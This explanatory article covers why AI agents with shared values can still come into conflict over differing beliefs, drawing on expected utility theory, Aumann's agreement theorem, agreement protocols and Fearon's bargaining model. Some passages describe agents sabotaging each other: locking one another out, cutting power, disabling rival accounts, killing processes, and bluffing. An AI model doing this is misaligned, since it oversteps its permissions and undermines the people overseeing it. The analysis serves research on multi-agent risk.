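# Conflict between AI agents that share values but disagree about facts or strategy

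## What it means to share values and still be in conflict

Agents with shared values are in conflict when they want the same outcome but work against each other because each believes the other's plan would defeat their common aim. They may be people, organisations or AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by acting on their own. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic describe AI agents taking on more tasks in shared codebases and markets, and expect encounters between them to multiply soon.

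Suppose a town puts two AI agents in charge of its reservoir. Agent A can open the gate in the dam and agent B can close it. Both want to minimize the town's total losses from flooded homes and failed harvests. If a storm comes while the reservoir is full, the town will flood. If the agents empty the reservoir and no storm comes, the farms will run short of water in summer. A thinks a storm is likely and opens the gate. B thinks it is unlikely and starts to close it. A then changes the password and B cuts the power to the motor, so the gate jams partway open, releasing too little water to make room for the storm but too much to leave enough for the summer. Each agent would rather have let the other have its way than end up with this result.

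### How the same values lead to opposite choices

A and B reach opposite choices by the same calculation. The standard theory of rational choice tells an agent to take the action with the highest expected value (economists say expected utility), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides that calculation into three parts. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. A probability function gives each possible state of the world a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the agent thinks it. A rule then combines them: multiply the value of each outcome by the probability of the state that leads to it, and add up the products. For an action g that leads to outcome x₁ in state E₁, to x₂ in state E₂ and so on,

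EU(g) = p(E₁)u(x₁) + p(E₂)u(x₂) + … + p(Eₙ)u(xₙ)

The term u represents an agent's values, and p represents its beliefs. Both agents in the table have the same u, but A puts the chance of a storm at 80 per cent and B at 10 per cent.

| Action | Value if a storm comes | Value if none comes | Expected value for A | Expected value for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the water | 90 | 40 | 80 | 45 |
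| Hold the water | 0 | 100 | 20 | 90 |

A's figure for releasing is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80, and the other figures are calculated the same way. Any agent with these values should release the water if it thinks the chance of a storm is above the break-even point of 40 per cent, and hold it otherwise. Two agents who disagree about whether a launch will succeed would come into conflict for the same reason.

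Sharing values in this sense takes more than ranking outcomes in the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a cook who can add one more egg to an omelet, though the egg may be rotten. A fresh egg makes a large omelet, a rotten one ruins it, and leaving the egg out makes a small one. Imagine two cooks who both prefer large to small and small to ruined, and who both think the egg 80 per cent likely to be fresh. One values the three results at 10, 6 and 0, so adding the egg (expected value 8) beats leaving it out (6). The other values them at 10, 9 and 0 and leaves the egg out. They agree on every fact and still choose differently, because they differ in how strongly they prefer one outcome to another. Agents share values when they rank all outcomes in the same order and with the same strength, which is to say that they have the same utility function. (The choice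 of scale makes no difference, just as a temperature is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit.)

An onlooker cannot tell from a single choice whether a quarrel is about values or about probabilities. Someone who sees only that B shut the gate could just as well conclude that B cares more about harvests than about homes. In principle, an agent's values and probabilities can be separated by looking at its full pattern of choices among gambles. Decision theorists have proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, they fit exactly one probability function and, apart from the choice of scale, one utility function.

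A and B disagree about a fact, since they assign different probabilities to how the world is. They could instead agree about the storm and disagree about strategy, assigning different probabilities to what an action would bring about. A might expect an open gate to lower the water in time, and B might expect it to flood a village downstream. Both kinds of disagreement can come from different evidence. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) points out that two rational people can hold different beliefs because they have different information. A may have this morning's radar images and B sixty years of rainfall records. Both kinds can also come from different priors, the probabilities agents start from before they see their evidence. If agents have the same prior, called a common prior, and reason correctly, any difference between their beliefs must come from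 a difference in what they have seen.

*Slow persuasion* (2019), an economic study of how one party feeds information to another, calls the conflict that different priors produce a "belief-based conflict of interest". It typically arises even when the parties have the same objectives. In the expected-utility case, this means they would have the same preferences if they knew the state of the world.

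### Sharing values, believing it, and common knowledge

Agents can share values without trusting each other. Suppose that B shuts the gate because it expects dry weather, and that A cannot see B's forecast. A may wrongly infer that B has different values because its makers built it to favour the farms. A then has reason to discount whatever B says about the weather, since an agent that favoured the farms would say the same thing.

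Even if agents A and B each correctly believe that the other has the same values, A may still suspect that B mistrusts it. If A expects B to lock it out as a precaution, A has a reason to lock B out first, even though it has no doubts about B's aims.

Common knowledge would remove that suspicion. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. Once a student says it aloud, they all learn that the others know it too, though none of them learns anything new about the instructor.

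This can change what people do. In a puzzle from the same entry, two diners have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one face is messy, which both already know, and says he will keep ringing a bell until everyone with a messy face has wiped it. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each diner then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce and would have wiped at once, so both wipe their faces at the second ring. Neither could have worked this out without the announcement.

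The entry discusses doubts about whether anyone attains strict common knowledge, and theorists have developed weaker notions, such as common belief, for situations where it seems impossible. Two AI agents from different developers might have only a good guess about each other's values, so a theorem that assumes common knowledge of values does not automatically apply to them.

### What else can look like a disagreement about facts

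One test is whether the conflict would end if the agents assigned the same probabilities to everything. A and B would stop at once. But if the water company told one agent to keep the level below 40 metres and the fire service told another to keep it above 45, agreeing on forecasts would not end the conflict, because the instructions are incompatible. The three Claude agents (Claude is Anthropic's AI model) that disabled rival accounts and killed processes in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* also had conflicting tasks.

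Agents can also agree on the facts and still be in conflict because they have different standards of fairness. Two towns that draw on one reservoir may agree about the rainfall and about how much a fight would harm them, while one insists on equal shares and the other on shares by population. Each would accept many settlements rather than fight, but each holds out for the one it considers fair. They do not have the same utility function, even if both sincerely say that they want a fair division.

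The meaning of "conflict" varies across the literature. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reserves the term for agents with different goals and calls every failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal "miscoordination". By that usage, A and B miscoordinated, no matter how hard they fought. The paper lists unequal information as one of the things that can cause such a failure.

Alignment is different from sharing values, since AIs aligned with different people need not have the same values. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, which is now often called intent alignment. The definition covers the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. In his example, an AI that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned, because it was trying to get her what she wanted. Two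 AIs aligned with the same person could therefore conflict over a weather forecast, or over what she wants, with one buying apples and the other returning them for oranges. The conflict over fruit is also a disagreement about facts, because her taste is a fact about the world. Asking her would settle it, and Christiano expects an aligned AI to consider asking, though it may misjudge when a question is worth the interruption.

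### Costly conflict and why it is a puzzle

The Center on Long-Term Risk, whose research includes how conflict between future AI systems might arise, takes its definition of costly conflict from Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most of what people can do.) A conflict is costly if there is an outcome that all the agents involved prefer to what actually happens. Economists call this *ex post* inefficiency because it compares what happened with what could have happened, regardless of what the parties expected.

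Suppose the jammed gate is worth 10 if the storm comes and 30 if it does not, while releasing the water would have been worth 90 if the storm comes and 40 if it does not. Releasing the water is better in either case, so both agents prefer it to the jammed gate, whatever they think of the forecast.

With shared values, though, inefficiency alone is too broad a test for conflict. Agents who rank outcomes identically both prefer the best available outcome to every other, so even an amicable decision counts as inefficient if it turns out badly. For example, they might agree to empty the reservoir before a dry summer. The jammed gate is a conflict because the agents caused the loss by working against each other. Clifton also notes that the definition does not single out particularly bad conflicts, since a wasted afternoon and a devastating war both meet it.

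Why would capable agents end up in conflict? The political scientist James Fearon asked this about states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that both sides know beforehand that war will be destructive, so they have a reason to look for a settlement that avoids the destruction. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept them from a bargain both would have preferred, even if each side expected to gain more than it lost by fighting.

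Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why rational states fight. One is that a state has private information, such as how willing it is to fight, and a motive to misrepresent it. The other is a commitment problem, in which a bargain exists but one side would later have reason to break it. Clifton adds miscoordination, where agents miss a peaceful solution because they misjudge what the other will do. Greater intelligence would probably help agents find a bargain, but it does not obviously remove any of these causes.

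Fearon's states want different things. Agents that share values have nothing to divide and no reason to care who wins, so a fight between them is even harder to explain. But each agent judges proposed settlements by its own probabilities, so a settlement that looks generous to A may look disastrous to B.

Game theorists study such situations by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each agent, such that no agent could do better by changing its choice while the others keep theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a couple lose each other in a four-storey department store. They are in equilibrium if both go to the same floor. That makes four good equilibria, and the couple can't work out which floor to pick just from their shared wish to meet.

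In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, though both players would sign a binding contract to cooperate.

In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each most wants to drive on while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst result for both. If both think the other is likely enough to swerve, both drive on and they crash. The reservoir agents were in much the same position. A estimated that the jam was worth 14 and giving way was worth 20, while B's estimates were 28 and 45.

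Players with the same values and the same probabilities can never be in a Prisoner's Dilemma or a game of Chicken, because every result is equally good for both. If their probabilities differ, they can be in any two-player game whatever. Let A give a storm probability p and B give it probability q, and pick any two payoffs, a for A and b for B, for some combination of moves. As long as p and q differ, there are shared values x (if the storm comes) and y (if it does not) that produce exactly those payoffs:

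px + (1 − p)y = a and qx + (1 − q)y = b

Subtracting one equation from the other gives x − y = (a − b)/(p − q). So a slight disagreement can put the agents in sharp conflict, but only if much depends on the disputed fact. This assumes that each agent keeps its own probability after hearing the other's.

### The kinds of evidence

There is little direct evidence about AI agents that share values and differ only about facts or strategy, so most of the research cited below concerns similar situations. Formal theory applies to AI agents only as far as they meet its assumptions, usually that they maximise expected utility. It can show whether a fight is possible under those assumptions, but not how often real systems fight. Researchers have also observed AI agents in experiments, but often the agents had incompatible instructions or separate interests, and Anthropic still reports a lot of uncertainty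 about what happens at scale.

Experiments with people can isolate a difference of belief by giving both sides a common goal or the same evidence. The results are hard to apply to AI agents, because people also bring pride and loyalty to a quarrel, and AI agents may or may not have either. Recorded conflicts between organisations or automated systems show real damage, but it is often hard to tell afterwards whether the parties disagreed about the facts or wanted different things. The case for very large losses rests only on arguments about future systems, which depend on premises about agents that nobody has yet been able to test.

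## Whether agents with the same values can go on disagreeing about facts

In the reservoir example, neither A nor B changed its probability of a storm after hearing the other's. The game theorist Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that ideally rational agents who start from the same prior could not keep disagreeing in this way. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal.

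The theorem makes three assumptions. First, the agents are Bayesian, which means that when they get new evidence, they rule out the states of the world it excludes and leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Second, they have a common prior. Third, their opinions are common knowledge, so it is not enough for A to overhear B's forecast. The agents do not need to share values or show each other their evidence.

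The proof starts with all the states that are still possible given what is common knowledge between A and B. A's evidence sorts these states into groups, one for each thing A might have observed. Since it is common knowledge that A's probability of a storm is p, A would arrive at p in every group. The probability of a storm over the whole set is an average of the groups' probabilities, so it is also p. By the same reasoning, sorting the set by B's evidence gives B's probability, q. Under a single prior the set has only one probability of a storm, so p equals q.

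A does not need to see B's rainfall records for this to work. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage quoted by Econlib, call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

### How two agents can talk their way to agreement

Aumann's theorem is about agents whose opinions are already common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed how opinions can become common knowledge. If two agents have a common prior and there are finitely many things each might have observed, they only need to take turns announcing their probabilities and update after each announcement.

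Suppose A and B think nine weather patterns are equally likely, and that a storm follows patterns 3 and 4 but none of the others. A's radar shows only whether the pattern is one of 1–4, one of 5–8, or 9. B's records show only whether it is one of 1–3, 4–6, or 7–9. Each knows which patterns the other can tell apart, but not what the other has seen today.

Today's pattern is 1. A knows that the pattern is one of 1–4 and puts the chance of a storm at 1/2. B knows that the pattern is one of 1–3 and puts the chance at 1/3. Releasing the water is the better choice if the chance of a storm is above 40 per cent, so A wants to release it and B wants to hold it.

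| Announcement | What the listener rules out | Listener's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| B announces 1/3 | Patterns 7–9, because B would have announced 0 | A: 1/2 |
| A announces 1/2 | Patterns 5 and 6, because A would have announced 0 | B: 1/3 |
| B announces 1/3 again | Pattern 4, because B would have announced 1 | A: 1/3 |

They now agree, and both want to hold the water. B announced the same number twice, and A changed its mind only after the second announcement. If B had seen that the pattern was one of 4–6, B would have learned from A's announcement that the pattern was 4 and become certain of a storm.

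Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that, for any number of steps, there are cases in which two agents keep repeating their own conflicting probabilities until the last step and only then agree. An onlooker who hears two agents restating their positions therefore can't conclude that they aren't listening to each other.

The agents also have to know a lot about each other's reasoning. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, finds four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his theorem does not state. The agents have common knowledge that they share a particular prior, that each updates it by Bayes' rule, that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it, and that they update only on truths. Lederman shows that weakening any one of these in natural ways can allow agents with a common prior to disagree. For instance, if A suspects that B has misread its records,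 A can no longer rule out patterns 7–9 when B announces 1/3.

### How long agreement takes

Agents in charge of a dam have limited time to talk, so it matters how many messages they need to reach agreement. *The Complexity of Agreement*, by the computer scientist Aaronson, shows that the conversation can be fairly short. He had conjectured that it might have to be absurdly long, which would explain why honest, rational people disagree. Two agents need at most 1/(δε²) messages for their estimates to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, however much each of them knows. For example, they need at most 64 messages to get within 25 percentage points with probability 75 per cent, and at most 1,000 to get within 10 points with probability 90 per cent.

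His proof tracks the square of the estimate held by whichever agent has just updated, averaged over all the states the prior allows. As long as the probability that the agents' estimates differ by more than ε is at least δ, each message raises this average by more than δε². Since estimates lie between 0 and 1, the average cannot exceed 1, so that probability must fall below δ within 1/(δε²) messages.

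Instead of exact numbers, the agents can send two-bit messages indicating whether the sender's estimate is higher than, lower than or about the same as that of an onlooker who has heard only the conversation. The number of messages still grows in proportion to 1/(δε²), though the constant in the proof is 3,072, which Aaronson did not try to reduce.

Aaronson assumes a common prior throughout, although people discussing his paper online sometimes say he relaxes that assumption. He instead relaxes the requirements of exact agreement and unlimited computing power. The probability 1 − δ is also calculated under the shared prior. If that prior is badly wrong about the world, he says, it seems difficult to prove anything.

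The computation is much harder than the communication. If a state of the world consists of n yes-or-no facts, the prior has to cover 2ⁿ states. Aaronson's agents get around this by sampling states, and they imitate perfect Bayesians so well that a referee with unlimited computing power could not tell the difference. The amount of computation does not depend on n, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and Aaronson calls the procedure impractical.

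A procedure for reaching agreement can be impractical even when two agents have a common prior and very loose targets (ε and δ both 1/2). *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), a mathematical study of agreement between people and AI systems, calculates that one such procedure could take about 10 to the power of 26 billion basic operations in this case. This is a worst-case limit for that procedure, so it does not prove that agents must do this much work to agree.

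Approximate agreement would remove most of A and B's reason to fight. Suppose A came down from 80 to 45 per cent and B went up from 10 to 35. They would still want opposite things, because the break-even point lies between their estimates. But each would expect to lose only 7.5 by giving way, down from 60 for A and 45 for B. Each would expect to lose about 42 by jamming the gate.

### Agreement without a common prior

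Some recent work replaces the common prior with a track record. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) considers two parties, A and B, such as a doctor and a predictive model, who face a new case every day. They exchange predictions until they agree and then see what happened. The paper's theorem assumes that both are calibrated in a particular sense. For example, the predicted event must have happened on 30 per cent of the days when B's latest figure was 20 per cent and A answered with 30.

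Perfect Bayesians with a correct prior meet this condition automatically, but an agent can also meet it without a prior. Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for turning any predictive model into one that approximately meets it. Over enough days, the predictions of two such parties come within ε of each other in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. On those days, their final predictions are also more accurate than their initial ones.

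In another version, the parties tell each other only which action they prefer. Within 1/(εδ) rounds, again on all but a fraction δ of the days, each considers the other's choice to be within ε of the best available. That is close to what A and B need, because neither has much reason to fight over a plan it considers almost as good as its own.

The method depends on repeated predictions. A and B could build a record of predictions about daily rainfall, but not about whether the dam would survive a flood that comes once in a thousand years. Two agents deciding whether to take a single irreversible step would have the same problem, unless they could agree on which of their past predictions were relevant.

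*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* starts instead with agents who have different priors. They exchange estimates until they have learned enough about the actual state for all their remaining beliefs to be consistent with a single prior. They then adopt that prior and continue with Aaronson's method. For two agents and one question, the number of messages grows in proportion to D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of possible states, which is about a billion for thirty yes-or-no facts.

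One questionable step in the proof is the assumption that as long as two agents disagree, one will eventually learn something unexpected from the other's messages. Suppose A and B have seen the same evidence, know each other's priors and still disagree. Nothing either announced would surprise the other, so it is hard to see how the procedure would get started.

### Agents can agree and still be wrong

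Suppose A and B each have a sensor that is equally likely to read 0 or 1, and a storm comes exactly when the two readings differ. Neither reading alone helps predict the storm, so both agents announce a probability of 1/2. They agree at once and learn nothing from each other, although they would know for certain whether a storm was coming if they exchanged readings. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, use a case like this to show that agents can agree without having combined what they know.

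Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare. With probability 1, a single step of their process brings the agents to the probability they would have reached by pooling their evidence. Different evidence almost always leads to a slightly different probability, so each agent can infer the other's evidence from the exact number. Agents who round to the nearest per cent would lose much of this information.

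*Collaborative Prediction* gives a condition under which parties who exchange only predictions make final predictions about as accurate as the best rule in a set of rules that use both parties' evidence. The condition is that whenever a rule in the set would do better than always guessing the average, at least one party can do slightly better than that guess using its own evidence. The two sensors don't meet this condition because neither helps without the other. For Bayesians with a common prior, the agreed estimate is at least as accurate as the best weighted sum of both sides' evidence, whatever the prior.

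In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) study agents who receive the same reward, and so share values in the sense used here. They construct cases in which the agents immediately agree on the best action but get only a tiny fraction of the reward that a short, well-designed conversation would have earned them.

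Agreement can also be temporary. A and B might agree to open the gate, keep talking, and then disagree when it is half open. Bedaywi and colleagues call agreement lasting when further conversation would never change the chosen action, and they show that reaching it can take exponentially more communication than handing over all the evidence. They also show that if a short, useful conversation exists, agents who know how their observations are related can efficiently find a fairly short one.

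### The dispute over common priors

Aumann's most disputed assumption is that agents have a common prior. The axioms of rational choice do not determine which prior an agent should have. The economist Stephen Morris argued in 1995 that rationality does not require people to have the same prior, any more than it requires them to have the same tastes.

Defenders of the assumption ask where different priors could come from. Aaronson recounts an argument by Cowen and Hanson about two people whose priors supposedly differ because they had different teachers. The two had the same prior before they met those teachers, so they differ only in experience. The same reasoning applies to any other influence, until perhaps only their genes are left to explain the difference. But how confident should you be in an opinion if you know that with other genes you would have held the opposite one? Hanson goes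 further and imagines a "pre-prior", a probability distribution over all the priors a person might have had. From that standpoint, it is unclear why Alice should give her own prior more weight than Bob's.

Aaronson calls the common prior assumption "fundamentally misguided". He says Sunday school teachers partly set five-year-olds' priors, so the children are not updating a shared prior over possible religions. If all rational agents had to share a prior, extraterrestrials would have to share it too, so human biology could not determine it. Mathematics does not obviously determine it either. One proposal gives a higher probability to experiences that a short computer program could generate, but which programs are short depends on the programming language. Aaronson suggests that different priors are part of what makes Alice and Bob different people. Alice can work out what she would believe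 with Bob's prior without having any reason to adopt that prior.

Hanson's argument may be stronger for AI agents than for people, who cannot look up where their priors came from. Suppose two models were trained on the same data and differ only because their training began from different random numbers. If they can see this in the training records, neither has a good reason to favour its own prior. But if their developers chose different data, each agent could argue that its own training was better, and they would again disagree about a fact.

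### Disagreements that more evidence does not settle

Different priors should matter less as evidence accumulates, provided the agents know how to interpret the evidence. Suppose A and B want to know whether the region is in a wet period or a dry one, and both consider the two equally likely. Every week a forecasting service reports "wet" or "dry". Both agents are 99 per cent sure that the service is right 80 per cent of the time.

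After many years, 60 per cent of the reports have been "wet". A service that was right 80 per cent of the time would have reported "wet" in either 80 or 20 per cent of weeks, so both agents rule out that accuracy rate. The remaining explanations are that the period is wet and the service is right 60 per cent of the time, or that the period is dry and the service is right 40 per cent of the time.

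If A always thought the better service ten times as likely as the worse one, and B always thought the reverse, A is now 91 per cent sure that the period is wet and B is 9 per cent sure. Further reports will not reduce the disagreement, because both explanations predict the same reports.

In this example the service behaved in a way that both agents had thought very unlikely. In *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016), Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz proved more generally that even a vanishingly small uncertainty about how signals relate to the truth can leave Bayesians still disagreeing substantially after infinitely many signals. This does not contradict Aumann's theorem, because the agents start with different priors about the signals. But two agents could easily overlook such a difference, since at first they would agree about almost everything.

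New evidence can even make agents disagree more. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of two people listening to a source argue that humans are changing the climate. One assumes that the source's claims tend to be true, and the other that they tend to be false. The more they hear, the more they disagree, even though each reasons correctly from their starting assumption.

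Oktar and colleagues distinguish between assigning different probabilities to a statement and representing its subject in different ways. Early astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe and those who put the Sun there made very similar predictions about where the planets would appear in the sky, so anyone who compared only these predictions would have thought they agreed. Both sides could also explain why stars look the same size all year, because one thought the stars stayed the same distance from the Earth and the other thought they were too far away for the Earth's movement to matter. The cycles of Venus were more useful evidence because the two theories made different predictions about them.

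AI agents could misunderstand each other in the same way. Suppose that by "storm" A means 50 millimetres of rain in a day, and B means enough water to overflow the dam. They might both announce a probability of 1/3 and believe they agree, even though they are talking about different events. Strictly speaking, this is another failure of the common prior, because, as Aaronson points out, agents with a truly common prior would assign the same probabilities to every possible meaning of an ambiguous sentence. A and B would clear up the confusion better by looking for cases they classify differently than by exchanging more probabilities.

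### Specialists who cannot share what they know

The internet forum question *Do agents with (mutually known) identical utility functions but irreconcilable knowledge sometimes fight?* describes an extreme case, in which everyone merges their utility functions into one and forms an interstellar community to pursue it. The members specialise until they can no longer understand each other's knowledge, and then disagree about where one field ends and another begins. For example, a decision theorist might claim to know things about the future of AI that machine learning researchers do not, and the researchers might not believe it. Even if everyone acts in good faith, each side may be tempted to impose its own way. The question is whether they would settle such disputes any differently from agents whose values differ.

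Several people replied by citing Aumann's theorem. One hoped future agents would be rational enough to nearly agree on the issues that matter. Another said people reach this kind of agreement all the time, as when a father believes his son's account of a cancelled train. A third objected that whether you believe what someone tells you depends on how credible you find them. The questioner thought these replies missed the point, because specialists cannot align their knowledge without losing the benefits of specialising.

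The work on agreement protocols partly answers this question. Agents can agree without understanding each other's evidence, and *Collaborative Prediction* explicitly addresses parties whose evidence is illegible to each other. But they need a common prior or a record of predictions that both can check. The decision theorist and the machine learning researchers may have neither, since few of their forecasts about the long-term future of AI have come true or failed yet. Their knowledge could also be useful only in combination, like that of the two sensors.

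The questioner also conjectured that it would not help to analyse such a dispute as a conflict of values. This is too strong for a single decision, because the equations for x and y showed that agents with shared values can have just as much reason to fight as agents with different ones. But agents with shared values have other possible ways to settle their disputes. They could run a test, or leave the decision to whichever of them has forecast better in the past. If the evidence brought their probabilities together, they would have no reason left to fight.

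### Which assumptions AI agents might meet

Copies of a single model come closest to having a common prior. Given the same input, they assign the same probabilities, and they are likely to mean the same thing by a word such as "storm". If they disagree only because they have seen different documents, exchanging estimates could bring them together. They would still need to know that they were copies and that they had been given the same goals. Copies also have the same blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than agreement between different models would be.

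Models from different developers may still have learned from much of the same text. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* suggests that if models learn largely from data produced by people, their priors may on average be close to ours. By the same reasoning, their priors may be close to each other's. This closeness is assumed, not measured, and being close on average may not help in new situations that the training data barely cover.

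No real AI system is a perfect Bayesian. Calibration is a more realistic standard, and developers can train for it wherever agents make many similar predictions and find out which were right. A log that both agents can read, and that each knows the other can read, would bring their announcements close to common knowledge. But the agents could not tell from the log whether the announcements were honest, and even agents with the same values can have reasons to be less than fully honest.

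## How a disagreement about facts can make both sides prefer fighting to yielding

Suppose A and B both care only about the common good and have to decide whether to launch a project. The project adds 100 to the common good if it works and takes away 100 if it fails. Not launching is worth 0. After they have finished talking, A still thinks the project is 90 per cent likely to work, and B still thinks it is 20 per cent likely.

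A estimates that launching is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80, while B estimates that it is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 100 = −60. If neither yields, they fight. The fight reduces the common good by 20, and each has an even chance of getting its way.

| What happens | Worth by A's estimate | Worth by B's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| B yields and they launch | 80 | −60 |
| A yields and they don't launch | 0 | 0 |
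| They fight | 20 | −50 |
| They toss a coin and comply with the result | 40 | −30 |
| They run a perfect test that costs 5 | 85 | 15 |

A expects 20 from fighting (half of 80, minus 20) and 0 from yielding. B expects −50 from fighting (half of −60, minus 20) and −60 from yielding, so neither yields. Each accepts a loss of 20 for an even chance of preventing what it considers a serious mistake, and neither cares about winning as such.

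An agent in this position fights if its chance of winning, multiplied by what it thinks is at stake, is more than the cost of fighting. A thinks 80 is at stake and B thinks 60 is. With an even chance of winning, B would yield if fighting cost more than 30. At the actual cost of 20, an agent with the same chance fights only if it thinks the project is more than 70 per cent or less than 30 per cent likely to work. If the project were a quarter of the size and fighting still cost 20, neither A nor B would fight.

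### Why tossing a coin does not settle it

A coin toss gives each agent the same even chance of getting its way as a fight would, without the losses from fighting, so it is worth 20 more than fighting to both. But whoever loses the toss would rather fight than comply. If A loses, complying is worth 0 to A and fighting is worth 20. If B loses, complying is worth −60 to B and fighting is worth −50. Clifton describes the same difficulty with two countries that draw lots for a holy site. The toss works only if the agents can bind themselves to the result before they know it.

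The example is in fact a Prisoner's Dilemma. Let each agent either insist on its own plan or offer to toss a coin and abide by the result. If only one insists, it gets its way, and if both insist, they fight. A then gets 80 if it alone insists, 40 if neither does, 20 if both do and 0 if only B does. B's figures for the corresponding cases are 0, −30, −50 and −60. Each does better by insisting, whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had tossed the coin. (If the fight cost more than 40, the game would be Chicken.)

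### What a test can do, and when there isn't one

With a perfect test, the agents launch only if the project is going to work. That is worth 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85 to A and 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15 to B, more than the 80 and 0 each would get from having its own way. Even A, which is nearly sure the project will work, gains from catching the one case in ten in which it would fail. The agents also don't have to promise anything, because they will agree once they have the result, and the one that was wrong will have no reason to fight.

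A fight loses 20 units of value and leads to the wrong decision half the time, and a wrong decision loses another 100. Whichever agent is right, a fight is therefore 70 units worse on average than making the right decision with no loss. Both agents would prefer a perfect test to a fight if the test lost less than 70 units.

The test does not have to be perfect. Suppose both agents know that it gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. A bad result lowers A's confidence from 90 per cent (odds of 9 to 1) to 69 per cent (9 to 4). A still wants to launch, but it yields because it would fight only at 70 per cent or above. A good result raises B's estimate from 20 to 50 per cent, and B yields. Either result ends the fight by reducing how much one side expects to lose by yielding, even if that side still prefers its own plan.

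Sometimes there is no such test. The launch may be the only way to find out, because no smaller version behaves like the real thing. In other cases, a test is possible but the result may come too late to launch. Each agent may also fear that the other will use the delay to get its own way.

The agents may also disagree about how reliable the test is. If A thought the test was right only 60 per cent of the time, a bad result would still leave A 86 per cent confident and ready to fight. A and B would then have to agree on the test's reliability before they could use it to settle their dispute.

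### Fearon's explanations applied to the launch

Fearon illustrates the puzzle of war with two states that bargain over $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each side more than $30. Such splits exist because fighting is costly.

The launch also has a range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, if A and B can agree to a lottery that gives the launch a chance between 25 and 83 per cent. At the ends of that range, one side expects only what it would get from a fight, which is 20 for A at 25 per cent and −50 for B at 83 per cent.

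Private information is one thing that could stop them from choosing something in this range. If each of Fearon's states is sure that it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies both. Likewise, suppose A and B each think they have a 90 per cent chance of winning. A now accepts only a lottery that gives the launch more than a 65 per cent chance, and B accepts only one that gives it less than 43 per cent, so no lottery satisfies both.

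Both sides could gain by telling each other what they know, so Fearon's explanation also depends on their having a motive to misrepresent it. His example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese had far better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved, but announcing this would not have helped, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe them.

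States bluff to get a larger share. Agents with shared values don't have that aim, but they can have just as strong a reason to bluff. B would give way if it thought its chance of winning was below one in three. A believes that a launch would benefit everyone, including B, so A estimates that a successful lie about its own strength is worth 60 more than a fight.

Uncertainty about the other's willingness to fight has a similar effect. Suppose B offers A a binding coin toss, worth 40 to A, and A doesn't know how much B would lose by fighting. If A insists, it gets 80 if B gives in and 20 if B fights. A should insist if it thinks B has more than a one-in-three chance of giving in, and sometimes B will fight. Fearon shows that a state in this position will, under very broad conditions, demand enough to risk war.

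His other main explanation is that the sides cannot commit to a deal, which is why the coin toss fails. He also considers a third, that some stakes cannot be divided, but finds it less convincing because governments can usually pay each other, link one issue to another, or take turns. Mafia families apparently avoided wars by holding lotteries for construction contracts. When France and Prussia disagreed over which prince should have the Spanish throne, nobody seems to have suggested that the candidates alternate, but that was because of political convention, not because the throne could not be shared. The political scientist Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. The launch fits Powell's view, since a lottery would divide it well enough if the loser would comply.

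Payments are of little use between agents with shared values, because moving money from A to B doesn't change the common good. Linking issues can still help. Suppose B values a second project at 90 and A values it at −20. A then values launching both projects at 60 and B at 30, so both prefer that to cancelling both, even though each thinks one of the projects is a mistake. If one project launches first, the agent who favors the other needs some assurance that it will follow.

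Whether Fearon's account covers A and B depends on why they disagree. He follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that fully rational agents with the same information have the same beliefs. If two analysts draw different conclusions from the same facts because the world is complicated, he calls that bounded rationality, meaning limits on their ability to reason. On this view, the launch example is a fully rational conflict only if A and B have seen different evidence. Agents with different priors, or with too little computing power to think the problem through, would not be fully rational by his definition, although they would compare fighting with yielding in the same way.

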